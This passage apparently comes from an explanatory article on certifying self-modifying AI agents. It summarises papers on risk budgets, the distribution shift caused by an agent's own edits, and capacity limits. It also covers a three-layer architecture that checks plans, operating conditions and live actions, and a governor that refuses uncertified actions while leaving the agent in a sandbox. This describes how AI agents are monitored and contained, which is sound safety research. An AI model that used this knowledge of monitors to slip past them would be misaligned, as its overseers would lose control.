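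*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) reuses Wu and colleagues' budget for an agent that edits its own settings, and notes that an edit changes the distribution of cases on which the system judges the agent. If the helper starts writing more persuasive emails, for example, it will receive replies that differ from those in its tests. The paper includes a correction for this change but doesn't prove that the combined method is safe.

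How far an agent can change itself also matters. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that guarantees that a learning system will perform well on new data, whatever the data's source, survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the whole family of models the agent could turn itself into. Capacity here means roughly how many different patterns a family of models can fit. A designer can impose such a limit, but it restricts what the agent can become.

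*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing certification into three layers. One checks a plan against the user's wishes and policies, another checks whether the agent is in conditions it is certified for, and a third monitors the action as it happens. If each layer does its job with probability 99%, the union bound gives a probability of at least 97% that all three do. But the probability for each layer still has to be justified. The paper lists as open problems how to estimate it from runs that aren't independent, how to keep the estimate valid when conditions change, and how to extend the method to several agents. All three problems arise in a tree of newly created agents.

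If nobody can justify a bound below 1 for a new agent's action, the only valid charge is 1, and the governor has to refuse the action. The agent can still work in the sandbox, and its creator can still read the results. But if the creator acts on the agent's advice, that action also needs a charge, which has to allow for the advice being bad.
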